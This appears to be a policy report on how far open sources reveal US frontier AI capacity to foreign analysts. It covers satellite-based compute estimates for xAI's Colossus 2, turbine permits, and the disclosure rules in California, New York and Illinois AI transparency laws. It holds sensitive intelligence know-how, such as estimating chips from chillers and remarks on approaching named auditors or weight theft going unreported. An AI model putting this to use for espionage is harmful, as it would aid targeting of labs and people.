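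Epoch AI believes the first cluster was running by October 19, 2025, when an image showed the turbines connected and the battery facility apparently complete. SpaceX's prospectus later put this cluster at about 110,000 GB200 processors and 210 megawatts. SemiAnalysis had published the same number of chips eight months before the prospectus. Musk had been posting about the site on X, his social network, and both groups of analysts read his posts, so SemiAnalysis had some information to base its figure on.

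Forecasts were less accurate. In November 2025, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) projected that Colossus 2 would have 1.4 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and would pass 1 gigawatt of total power in February. The current estimate of its computing capacity is about a fifth lower, and the site reached a gigawatt several months later than projected. xAI itself had projected that reaching a gigawatt would take only 12 months.

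### Musk's gigawatt

On January 17, 2026, Musk posted that Colossus 2 was operational, called it the first gigawatt training cluster in the world and promised 1.5 gigawatts in April. xAI advertised 550,000 Nvidia chips for the site. Two days later, Epoch AI published a satellite image and estimated that the site had only about 350 megawatts of cooling, too little to run that many chips at full power even in winter. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*, reprinted by 3DTested (2026), compared the two claims. Epoch AI expected the site to reach a gigawatt in May.

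The table summarizes the construction record that Epoch AI has since compiled. IT power is the power available to the computing equipment, without cooling.

| Date | State of the site | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 19, 2025 | Turbines and batteries apparently connected | 239 MW | 278,000 |
| January 13, 2026 | First array of large outdoor coolers almost complete | 239 MW | 278,000 |
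| April 6, 2026 | First array working, second about half built | 490 MW | 556,000 |
| June 15, 2026 | Third building's roof half complete | 946 MW | 1,112,000 |
| February 25, 2027 (forecast) | Third building complete | 1,531 MW | 1,824,000 |

According to this record, Colossus 2 had about a quarter of a gigawatt when Musk announced a full gigawatt. The chip count was also well short of 550,000. Even by June, the clusters in the prospectus added up to 440,000 chips.

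SpaceX was more careful in the prospectus, where a false statement could bring a lawsuit. It claimed the first "gigawatt-scale" training cluster there too, but its figure of about 1.0 gigawatt covers Colossus 1 and Colossus 2 together. A table in the prospectus lists 0.8 gigawatts for the company's AI business at the end of 2025 and 1 gigawatt at the end of March. By these figures, even the two sites combined probably had less capacity in January than the gigawatt Musk claimed.

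Even the 0.8 gigawatts looks high. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* (2026) puts the older site at 340 megawatts, and adding the 239 megawatts at Colossus 2 gives 579. SpaceX may have counted its second cluster at Colossus 2, another 110,000 chips, before the cooling for it was ready. That cluster would bring the total to 830 megawatts, or about 0.8 gigawatts. SpaceX calls its measure "nameplate compute draw", and a nameplate figure normally means the most that equipment could draw, whether or not it is running.

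People also use "gigawatt" for different quantities. In mid-June the servers at Colossus 2 could draw about 830 megawatts, and all the computing equipment 946. The whole facility, including cooling and other overheads, would need roughly 1,300 megawatts, based on Epoch AI's usual multiplier of 1.4 for companies that are not hyperscalers. A reader in Beijing comparing two sites has to check that both figures measure the same thing, or the comparison may be wrong by more than half.

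### Turbines across the state line

There are many documents about the gas turbines in Southaven, mostly because residents objected to them. Mississippi's regulators allowed portable turbines to run for up to a year without an air permit. In February 2026 the civil rights organization NAACP and several environmental groups gave notice that they would sue over 27 unpermitted turbines. In March the state approved 41 permanent turbines with a combined capacity of 1.2 gigawatts. The NAACP sued in April.

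In July, emails from the regulator showed 59 temporary turbines without permits, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*. By the end of the month the count was 69, with a capacity of about 1,775 megawatts, according to Gaffney in *The data center backlash comes for SpaceXAI's Colossus*. If the company had acknowledged about 30, an analyst who believed it would have estimated about 770 megawatts at the average of 26 megawatts per turbine, less than half the true capacity.

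So Musk claimed more computing power than the site had, while the company acknowledged fewer turbines than it was running. Musk's claim could impress customers and investors, while the true number of turbines could alarm an air regulator. Something similar had happened at Colossus 1. According to the Federation of American Scientists (FAS), photographs taken from a chartered flight in the spring of 2025 showed 35 turbines there, when xAI had permits for 15. A satellite image from that October showed 12.

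Turbine capacity can also lead to an overestimate of computing capacity. Dividing 1,775 megawatts by 1.4 gives about 1,270 megawatts for computing equipment, a third more than Epoch AI's estimate. Some of the turbines were probably spares or had arrived before the chips they were to power. Epoch AI's own calculation from the turbines in June gave about 900 megawatts.

Batteries are easier to count. SpaceX and utility executives called the battery at the Memphis hub the largest in the country but gave few details. In a satellite image from July, Canary Media's *xAI has quietly built a massive battery at its Memphis data center* found 720 Tesla Megapacks, which are battery units the size of shipping containers.

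The air quality lawsuit made public some information about how the Pentagon ranks its AI suppliers, which a foreign intelligence service would normally have to work to find out. In June the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that shutting off the power would threaten national security. In a sworn declaration, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer told the court that Grok was one of only four proprietary frontier models able to support national security work. SpaceX also warned in its prospectus that an injunction or a revoked permit could harm its AI business, according to The Decoder's *SpaceX IPO filing shows billions in AI losses*.

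Local records help predict what comes next. On July 30 SpaceX announced an agreement with Mississippi's environmental regulator to remove all the temporary turbines (Nguyen, 2026, *SpaceXAI to remove 69 temporary turbines at Southaven facility by 2027*). The 41 permanent turbines will replace them by July 2027. Generation at Southaven will therefore fall from about 1.8 gigawatts to 1.2 unless the company finds another source.

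The other source is the electricity grid. On November 29, 2026, the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a large public power supplier, announced that it had connected Colossus 2. Musk said the connection added almost 1 gigawatt. Voltgrid News' *SpaceX Colossus 2* (2026) found that the TVA had given no figure and that its last documented approval was for more than 100 megawatts.

The difference matters for the third building. At Epoch AI's forecast of 1,531 megawatts of IT power, the completed site would need about 2.1 gigawatts in total. The permanent turbines and the gigawatt Musk claims from the grid would just cover that. With only 100 megawatts from the grid, the site would have 1.3 gigawatts, about enough for the equipment it already has. Musk's claim is plausible because it matches what the expansion would require, but the TVA has not confirmed it. Harress (2026), in *Two more SpaceXAI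 data centers planned for Southaven*, reported in early November that Musk had announced two additional buildings there, with more permits in preparation.

### From fans to chips

Epoch AI publishes its method in enough detail for other analysts to repeat it. Its researchers start with a lead, such as a news story, a company announcement or a social media post. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, they searched satellite images of the county and recognized buildings like those at an Amazon site in Indiana. Unlike a warehouse, an AI data center has cooling units outside, rows of backup generators and usually a substation nearby.

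The next step is to estimate power from the cooling equipment. Almost all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so the cooling limits how many chips can run. Epoch AI's researchers identify the type of unit, count its fans, and measure the fans and the floor space. A statistical model, fitted to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products, converts these measurements into a cooling capacity. The researchers then calculate:

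IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. Colossus 2 had 121 chillers in September 2025, at about 1.65 megawatts each.

Permits provide a check on these estimates. An air permit for backup generators lists their number and capacity, which often matches the site's peak demand, though the largest new sites increasingly have less backup than that. At a Google data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the model estimated the capacity of seven cooling towers at 210.5 megawatts, and the cooling water flow listed in a permit converts to about 212 megawatts.

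To turn power into chips, the researchers need to know what kind of chip is inside. If the company has not disclosed it, they infer it from what the owner has been buying, allowing three months between sale and installation. They then calculate:

chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server overhead × IT overhead)

Server overhead covers the other parts of a server, such as memory. IT overhead, which Epoch AI sets at 1.14, covers the remaining computing equipment in the building. The last step is to convert to H100-equivalents.

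For Colossus 2 in June 2026, the cooling equipment alone suggested about 850 megawatts of IT power. Epoch AI's figures for the site imply 2.15 kilowatts per chip with overheads included, and a speed of 5 × 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second. The calculation is then:

850,000 kilowatts ÷ 2.15 kilowatts ≈ 395,000 chips

395,000 × (5 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ÷ (1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>) ≈ 1.0 million H100-equivalents

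Epoch AI's usual error factor of 1.4 in either direction gives ranges of 607 to 1,190 megawatts, 280,000 to 550,000 chips, and 0.7 million to 1.4 million H100-equivalents.

The published estimate of 1.112 million H100-equivalents is instead based on SpaceX's prospectus, which gives two clusters of 110,000 chips and an expansion of at least 220,000 more. The estimate converts these 440,000 chips directly to H100-equivalents. Multiplying the servers' 830 megawatts by 1.14 gives the 946 megawatts in the table. Epoch AI's best number for Colossus 2 therefore relies on the company's own figures. The satellite image is decent support for it, agreeing to within about 10%, but does not provide a separate count of the chips.

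The prospectus's "110,000 GB200 processors" could mean 220,000 chips, because Nvidia uses "GB200" for a module with two B200 chips. Epoch AI has found that people in the industry usually mean single chips when they give such numbers, and the power figure supports that reading. Dividing 210 megawatts among 110,000 chips gives 1.9 kilowatts each, close to what SemiAnalysis had assumed. Dividing it among 220,000 gives less than a kilowatt for each chip and its share of the server, too little for a B200 at full power.

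The factor of 1.4 covers errors in power but not in the type of chip. The largest site by power in November 2026 was the one Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 megawatts. It has only about 818,000 H100-equivalents, because Amazon installs its own Trainium chips there. Colossus 2 gets about 50% more computing speed per megawatt. An analyst who knew a site's power but misidentified its chips could easily misestimate its computing speed by that much.

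The factor may be somewhat optimistic. Judging from product specifications, a cooling unit's true capacity could be half or double what the model predicts. In practice, the model's results have fallen between 77% and 118% of the reference values, but Epoch AI adjusted the model using those same references, so it may do worse on unfamiliar equipment. Even if the true cooling capacity were double the estimated 350 megawatts, it would be 700 megawatts, still far short of the gigawatt Musk claimed in January.

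### The free database and its competitors

Epoch AI's database opened with 13 sites and about 15% of the AI compute delivered worldwide. By late November 2026 it had 96 sites with 15.1 gigawatts of IT power, and its share had risen to 46%. Much of the missing compute is probably in smaller buildings. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) describes a threshold of roughly 100 megawatts for American sites and a lower one for sites abroad. Amazon's standard buildings are another gap because they can house tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling equipment outside.

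The power figures are also for capacity, not use. Epoch AI estimates that data centers draw 60% to 80% of their capacity on average, because equipment stands idle or needs maintenance. For Colossus 2, that would be about 570 to 760 megawatts.

Anyone can download the whole database. Epoch AI's *Frontier Data Centers* (2025) provides it as a spreadsheet, under a license that allows reuse with credit to the source. The ranking page includes two lines of code that load it. Epoch AI's *Satellite explorer* labels the cooling units, substations and generators on the images, so a beginner can learn what each looks like. An analyst in Shanghai can use all of this without an account with a satellite company.

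SemiAnalysis provides its exact figures for individual sites only in the model it sells to clients. It says it used that model to predict Oracle's big data center contracts months before they were announced. It also publishes some findings to attract business. The first half of its Colossus 2 report, which included the chiller count and the connection to Southaven, was free, while the second half, on xAI's training methods and prospects, was for subscribers.

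According to FAS, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued in late 2024 that satellite images reveal little about the number of chips, their type or their power use. FAS concedes that a camera cannot see through a roof but considers broad estimates of capacity worthwhile. Colossus 2 partly supports both views, because cooling equipment gave a good estimate of power, but the best evidence for the chips came from the company.

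FAS also suggests examining images taken before the roof goes on, when marks on the foundations may show where the rows of server racks will stand. An analyst can estimate the number of racks from these marks. Images can also expose premature announcements. In April 2025, Khazna announced that the steel structures were complete at a data center it is building in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, but an image from earlier that month showed that parts of the foundation were still missing.

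Image resolution limits what an analyst can identify. The free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites have a resolution of ten meters per pixel, enough to show cleared land and new buildings but not fans. FAS recommends 50 centimeters or better for identifying equipment, and seeing the small fans on air-cooled chillers requires better than 30 centimeters. A recent image of that quality costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Epoch AI lists five high-resolution images of Colossus 2, which together probably cost a few tens of thousands of dollars at most.

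### What China could see without Western trackers

Without Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis, a Chinese analyst would still have Musk's posts, SpaceX's prospectus, the court case and the Mississippi permit records. After May 2026, the analyst could get the number of chips and the power of each cluster at Colossus 2 from the prospectus alone, and would lose little by not having the trackers. Before then, someone without satellite images might have believed the January claim of a gigawatt.

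News of the site reaches China quickly. 东方财富网's *SpaceX吉瓦级数据中心正式接入TVA电网 马斯克称将新增近1吉瓦供电* (2026), a financial site's copy of a Cailian newswire report, appeared on December 2, three days after the grid announcement. It covered the 41 permitted turbines, the agreement to remove the other 69, and the Mississippi permit board's November 10 decision to uphold the permit. It also reported that the TVA had not confirmed Musk's claim of nearly one gigawatt of added power. IT之家's *马斯克宣布 SpaceX Colossus 2 数据中心接入美国最大公共电网，新增近 1 吉瓦供电* (2026) appeared 14 minutes later.

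The Cailian report also mentioned that SemiAnalysis had listed Colossus 2 as the world's first gigawatt data center, so some of the American firm's findings reach Chinese readers who have never paid for its model. The report is evidence that Chinese journalists follow the site through other people's reporting, but it doesn't show whether anyone in China has looked at the chillers.

Chinese companies can photograph American facilities. On May 8, 2026, the United States sanctioned three of them over satellite images that helped Iran during Operation Epic Fury, the American military campaign against the country. According to the U.S. Department of State's *Fact Sheet* (2026), The Earth Eye supplied images to Iran, and Chang Guang Satellite Technology photographed American and allied military facilities at Iran's request. The third, MizarVision, had published open-source images that detailed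 American military activity.

These were images of military sites, and the facilities that the department describes as Iran's targets were in the Middle East. The fact sheet doesn't mention data centers, but it shows that one Chinese company can direct its satellites at particular American facilities for a customer, and that another has analysts who can interpret such images for publication. Finding chillers beside a warehouse in Memphis takes similar skills and is in some ways easier, since the building doesn't move and nobody has tried to camouflage it. It is less clear whether Chinese commercial images are sharp enough for an analyst to count the small fans, because the department did not give their resolution.

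Sanctions don't prevent Chang Guang's satellites from passing over Tennessee. The United States had already sanctioned the company in 2023, and that did not stop it. The State Department also accuses it of supplying images to the Houthis, an armed movement in Yemen, for attacks on American forces.

A Chinese organization with its own satellites might have newer information than the trackers. The latest high-resolution image on Epoch AI's page for Colossus 2, last updated in August, is from June 23, and the page's estimate was still 946 megawatts in November. If part of the third building had started up in the autumn, a recent picture of its cooling equipment could show this before Epoch's free database did.

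Some evidence would be harder to collect from China. Epoch AI also used drone images of Colossus 2, and it took images from a plane to expose the extra turbines at Colossus 1. A Chinese analyst would have to wait for Americans to publish such pictures, or hire someone in Memphis. Labor is a larger difficulty, because finding 96 sites and keeping their records up to date takes a team, while watching one famous building is easy. But Epoch AI publishes its results for free. Its analysts have also used the same method to study a Huawei data center in China.

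### What the chips are computing

The best public evidence of what Colossus 2 was computing is a sentence in SpaceX's prospectus, which Willison (2026) highlighted on May 20. The company disclosed that it was training Grok 5, its next large model, at Colossus 2. In the same passage, it disclosed that Anthropic was renting capacity at both Memphis sites. An analyst could not have learned that a competitor's work was running in the building by tracking every cooling unit from delivery to operation.

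Epoch AI believes that Anthropic uses all of Colossus 1, but it is still unclear how the chips in Colossus 2 are divided. Epoch's main page lists Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Cursor, a maker of programming tools, as users of Colossus 2, without giving each company's share of the chips. Its satellite explorer lists only Anthropic, and another satellite image would not resolve the discrepancy.

Heat-sensing cameras may eventually show how heavily a site is being used. FAS cites HotSat-2, a commercial satellite launched in March 2026, which can record heat in patches as small as 3.5 meters across. Such images might show whether a building at Colossus 2 was running or idle. They could not distinguish training from chatbot use if both produced the same heat, and they would not reveal the data or the training method.

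The use of the chips can also change faster than the buildings. SpaceX told investors it could take back capacity for its own projects, and either side can end the Anthropic agreements early. Several hundred thousand chips could then pass from one frontier lab to another without visible change to the site.

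## What the California, New York and Illinois transparency laws make public

Images of Colossus 2 reveal a lot about its cooling but nothing about the models it produces. Foreign readers can look for information about the models in documents that American states have begun to require from AI developers. California's law took effect on January 1, 2026. New York's and Illinois's take effect on January 1, 2027, though Illinois's heaviest duties begin a year later. All three require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risk, but none requires them to publish how much compute they use.

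### One definition in three states

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (*California SB 53*, 2025) defines a frontier model as a broadly trained, general-purpose model that took more than 10<sup>26</sup> integer or floating-point operations to train. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. Most of the duties fall on large frontier developers, which together with their affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

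Unlike California's law, the version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 covered a model only if the compute for training it had also cost more than $100 million, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. It also covered some smaller models made by distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of another. The governor signed the act on December 19, 2025, and an amendment to it on March 27, 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment replaced the cost test with California's definition, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Outside readers lost a little information through this change, because under the first version they would have known that the compute for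 each of the largest covered models had cost more than $100 million.

Illinois became the third state with an AI transparency law on July 6, 2026, when its governor signed the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) notes that the act goes further than the other two laws by requiring large developers to pay for an independent audit every year. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard, since a frontier developer is unlikely to avoid all three states. Readers in China can therefore expect much the same documents from every large American lab.

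### Published, sent to officials, or not required

A large developer must publish two documents. One is a framework that describes the developer's procedures for assessing and reducing catastrophic risk, which the laws define as the risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The model would have to do so by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human oversight, or by escaping control. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes an important change, it has 30 days to publish the new version and justify the change.

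The other document is a transparency report, due no later than the release of a new or substantially modified model. Smaller frontier developers have to publish this one too. The report gives the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions on use. A large developer also summarizes its risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. It can put all this in a system card, which labs already publish with a model to describe its tests, abilities and risks.

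The table sorts the main duties by who can see the result. It draws on SB 53, the amended New York text in the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

| Information | California | New York, from 2027 | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for catastrophic risk | Published | Published | Published from 2028 |
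| Report on each released model | Published | Published | Published |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Redacted report published, from 2028 |
| Assessments of risk from internal use | Officials only | Officials only | Officials only |
| Critical safety incidents | Officials only, within 15 days | Officials only, within 72 hours | Officials only, within 72 hours |
| Main owners, office addresses | Not required | Filed with officials | Filed with officials, from 2027 |
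| Training compute, number of chips, data center sites | Not required | Not required | Not required |
| Training data and methods | Not required | Not required | Not required |

The Illinois act gives no separate starting date for model reports or incident reports, so developers probably owe them from January 2027.

A few provisions come close to revealing the missing figures. New York and Illinois require a large developer to file the addresses of its main place of business and each office it has in the state, which would not cover a data center in Tennessee. California's SB 53 creates a consortium to plan a public computing cluster. If the legislature funds it, the consortium must analyze the public, private and nonprofit cloud infrastructure in California. That analysis might tell outsiders something about capacity in the state, but not about any lab's share of it. New York's regulators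 may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, so they could eventually require developers to report compute without a new law.

The European Union's AI Act does require developers of general-purpose models to record the compute used in training and give the figure to the EU's AI Office on request. Officials have to keep it confidential, so a reader in Beijing won't learn it from this process unless it leaks.

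The ownership filings may interest foreign readers more than the addresses do. A private company must name everyone who owns 5% or more of it or did in the previous five years. For a listed company the threshold is 50%, and its securities filings already name large shareholders. OpenAI was still private in the autumn of 2026, so its filing could contain new information. Neither act exempts these filings from public records requests, though other exemptions in state law might apply.

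New York will also publish a list of the large developers that have filed, and an earlier version of the Illinois bill contains the same rule. The definitions are not limited to American companies, so a Chinese developer that met both tests and offered its model in New York would also have to file.

### What 10<sup>26</sup> gives away

The threshold is the only number in these laws that has anything to do with the size of a training run. If a developer publishes a report because SB 53 requires it, the reader knows that the model's training compute exceeded 10<sup>26</sup> operations. At the end of 2026 that is a low bar. Suppose one developer used all of Colossus 2, with its 1.1 million H100-equivalents, at 40% of peak speed. It would pass the threshold after

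10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (1.1 million × 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4) ≈ 115,000 seconds,

or about 32 hours. A run of 90 days would come to 6.8 × 10<sup>27</sup> operations, 68 times the threshold. A report on the 32-hour model and a report on the 90-day model would look the same in this respect.

Even the lower limit applies to a total and not necessarily to one run. All three laws count later fine-tuning (further training on selected examples) and reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) along with the original training. If a company used 7 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations on the original run and 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> on reinforcement learning, the model would be covered even though neither stage reached the threshold by itself. The reader can't tell how the total splits between the stages, which would be useful for a competing lab to know.

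A company that starts a training run intending to pass 10<sup>26</sup> operations becomes a frontier developer before the run reaches that threshold. A new name on New York's list would therefore show that the company had revenue of over $500 million and had at least begun a run of that size. This could be news about a little-known company, but not about OpenAI or Google.

Absence from the list is weaker evidence than presence on it. CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* warns that developers who want to avoid regulation have an incentive to count compute creatively. It compares them to bank customers who split up large transactions to avoid the reports banks must file on any above $10,000. The laws also don't mention compute used for failed experiments or for generating training data with other models. A developer could probably leave both out of its total, and an outsider estimating all the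 compute used to develop a model would have to add them back.

California may revise the threshold. Its Department of Technology must recommend by January 1, 2027, and every year after that, whether the definitions need updating. It must consider, among other things, whether people other than the developer can verify that a model is covered. Outsiders can't currently do that without knowing the training compute, so a definition they could verify might have to use something easier to observe or make more information about compute public.

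### Reading a framework and a transparency report

A foreign engineer will learn almost nothing about training from a model report that contains only the legal minimum. The report lists the languages and output types the model supports, along with its release date, and a series of these dates shows how quickly the company releases new models. It doesn't have to include the model's size, its training data or the length of the training run, so a lab that discloses these does so by choice. The company's framework must also describe how it decides that a model has changed enough to need a new report, which may give some idea of how it updates its models between major releases.

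The framework must describe how the company protects the weights of unreleased models from unauthorized changes or transfers by outsiders or its own staff. This is probably the most useful item for a spy. Even a general description could show whether a company worries more about its employees or about hackers. It also confirms that the company has unreleased weights worth protecting, though a foreign service would have guessed that.

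In the framework, the company must also explain how it reviews a model before using it extensively in-house, and how it manages the risk of the model evading human oversight. This shows how the company handles powerful models before release, but not whether it has one now. Under SB 53, a developer deploys a model only when it makes the model available to a third party, and access mainly for development or testing doesn't count. A lab can therefore use a model internally for a year without publishing a report on it. Claude Mythos Preview probably required a report, since the organizations with access were third parties with a use for the model.

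Earlier versions of a framework may be worth keeping. When a company changes its rules on cyberattack capabilities, for example, it has to justify the change publicly within 30 days. A reader can only guess what the company saw in its own tests, but the deadline makes the timing fairly precise.

From 2028, the Illinois law will also make audit reports public. The auditor must assess the company's internal controls in detail and describe the kinds of information it reviewed. The report must also name the people who worked on the audit, who are outsiders and may have read the company's unredacted documents. The company can probably redact their names, but if it doesn't, a foreign intelligence service will have a short list of people to approach. Illinois also requires the risk summaries in each model report to be machine-readable. This is meant to make companies' claims easier to verify, but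 it would also let an analyst in Shanghai collect every summary automatically.

### Redactions and closed files

In all three states, a developer may redact a published document where necessary to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with another law. It must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. The SEC's rule for Anthropic's contracts allowed redaction only of immaterial details, whereas the state laws let a developer remove important passages from its framework if they are, for example, trade secrets.

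A redaction shows that something was removed, but a developer with no duty to disclose its training compute can omit the figure without any sign that it is missing.

The public cannot see the reports that go to officials. SB 53 exempts incident reports, assessments of risk from internal use and whistleblower reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets anyone request state documents. The state constitution protects access to official papers, so the legislature had to give a reason for the exemption. It found that releasing these reports could threaten public safety or hinder the response to an incident. New York and Illinois have similar exemptions, and the one in Illinois also covers the unredacted audit report and the auditors' notes.

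According to the National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), California's Office of Emergency Services is expected to start publishing anonymized annual summaries of incidents by January 1, 2027. New York's first report is due in January 2028 and Illinois's a year later. Because the laws cover only a handful of companies, a reader who follows the news closely could sometimes guess which lab had an incident despite the anonymity. The agencies must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security.

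The risk summaries that developers send to states could attract spies. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using their own models internally. By 2028 agencies in three states will hold these summaries, which may refer to models the public has never heard of. California must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, but the laws cannot guarantee that a state emergency office will protect its files as well as a frontier lab protects its own.

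Under the reporting rules, theft of a model's weights is a critical safety incident only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign intelligence service copied the weights and nobody got hurt, the developer would apparently have no duty under these laws to report the theft, even to officials. Gluck's comparison shows that New York's original bill was stricter, counting theft of weights whenever there was demonstrable evidence that it had increased the risk of critical harm.

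### Does mandatory disclosure help rivals?

Chinese developers can read the documents that companies post for Californians as easily as Californians can. The worry is that American law makes the leading labs inform these competitors, who have no matching duty to inform the Americans. The usual reply is that the laws reveal how companies manage risk, not how they build models.

The reply is right about methods. None of the required contents would help an engineer train a better model, and the redaction rule covers anything sensitive that might be included. The laws also added less than their opponents might suppose. California's legislature found that the major developers were already publishing frameworks voluntarily, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* concludes that only the modest state bills, which mirror industry practice, became law.

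Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes what the law left out from its predecessor, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have imposed duties before training began and based its fines on the cost of the compute. A court case over such a fine would have had to establish that cost, quite possibly in public.

The reply is weaker for disclosures about what models can do. A large developer must summarize the results of its catastrophic risk assessments, and these can show that a model can do something no earlier model could. A rival doesn't learn the method, but knowing that something is possible can be enough for a lab or ministry to fund work on it. Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, used this kind of information in his article on cyberattacks. If rivals race harder when they believe they are close, as in the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues,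 a summary of test results could affect the race without revealing any method.

The laws may also make these documents more reliable for foreign readers, because they bar developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. In California, a large developer can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a company like Anthropic, which spent as much on compute and infrastructure roughly every 13 minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The embarrassment of a case brought by the attorney general might deter a company more.

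Supporters of the laws mostly argue from safety. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can follow. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace published a longer defense in November, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), with Scott Singer as lead writer. It says SB 53 relies on companies to design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, then lets government check the claims. It argues that officials need evidence soon, because acting too early may lock in bad rules and waiting may leave the public exposed. Several contributors have since moved to organizations with a stake in the matter: one to Anthropic, one to OpenAI and one to the California office that receives the incident reports.

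Neither argument requires the public to see everything. Government can check claims in private, and much of SB 53 already works that way. Safety and secrecy therefore conflict most over the two published documents, and there the conflict is much more about test results and security practices than about training.

California could soon make more information public. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes recommendations for a stronger law that the state released on November 18, 2026. Under these recommendations, the state would set baseline standards itself. Companies would have to accept independent testing at every stage, including training, and report more kinds of incidents. The state could order an emergency shutdown and cap the use of AI that designs its own successor. The recommendations also call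 for transparency about automated AI research, the use of AI to develop better AI.

The legislature may reject or weaken these proposals. But automated research is a way of building models, so a duty to disclose it would cover how developers build models as well as how they manage risk. Testers who examined a model during training would also know about it long before its release. How much China learned would depend largely on whether the reports went to the public or only to officials, and on how well the testers kept secrets.

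### Where federal preemption stands

Congress could override (preempt) the state laws with a federal one. Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026) notes that Congress had passed no comprehensive AI law by September 1, 2026. In mid-November, Newsom was still attacking the federal government for failing to provide any meaningful oversight. The state laws therefore stood, and California's was in force.

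All three laws let a state agency designate a federal standard at least roughly as strict as the state's own, which developers may then choose to follow instead. California and New York allow this only for incident reports, while Illinois also allows it for frameworks and audits. Morrison Foerster thinks such clauses make a court less likely to find that federal law implicitly preempts the state laws.

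Industry, as well as the White House, is pressing for one national law. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a plan for a federal framework on June 2, 2026, the day after a White House order on advanced AI. OpenAI's *A blueprint for a federal framework* treats the three state laws as harmonized approaches that the federal government could build on. Preemption bills often spare "generally applicable" laws, but the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws* finds little agreement on what that phrase covers. About the only safe reading is that it means laws that do not single out AI, and SB 53 clearly singles out AI.

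Foreign readers might still be able to learn about American frontier models from public disclosures under a federal law. According to the Foundation for American Innovation, the FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would require every frontier developer, whatever its size, to publish a report on each new frontier model. Incident reports would go to the Department of Commerce, whose secretary could suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

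## What labs leave out when they release a closed model

American labs used to voluntarily publish the training figures that the state laws leave out. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, gave the model's size as 175 billion parameters (also called weights) and its training compute as about 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) omitted the model's size, hardware, training compute, data makeup and training method, citing competition and the safety implications of large models.

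One chart in the GPT-4 report shows how OpenAI withheld the model's training compute. OpenAI fitted a curve to the prediction errors of much smaller models, each trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and the curve accurately forecast GPT-4's error. But the chart's horizontal axis gives compute as a fraction of GPT-4's, not in FLOP. Competitors learned that a lab can forecast the result of a large training run from much smaller ones, but they did not learn how much compute GPT-4 used.

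### What the current documents contain

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, 2026. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) describes them as the same underlying model with different safeguards. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports no meaningful difference between the training section of their system card and those of earlier cards, so the September card for version 5.1 is a good guide to the new one. The September card has more than 200 pages, with less than one page on training data and process.

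OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), also from September, has two short paragraphs on the subject. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has about one page on model training, according to its contents list. Google also publishes shorter model cards, and Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page lists one for Argon, updated on October 13. The table uses an older card from the same series, Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card*, which names the training hardware.

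| | Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | GPT-6 Astra | Gemini 3 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Training compute | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Chips | Not given | Not given | Google's TPUs, no number |
| Training time | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Data | Web pages, public and private datasets, output of other models; knowledge up to June 2026 | Similar sources, plus users' conversations and work by hired professionals; over 10 trillion tokens of text | Text and other media, filtered for harmful content |
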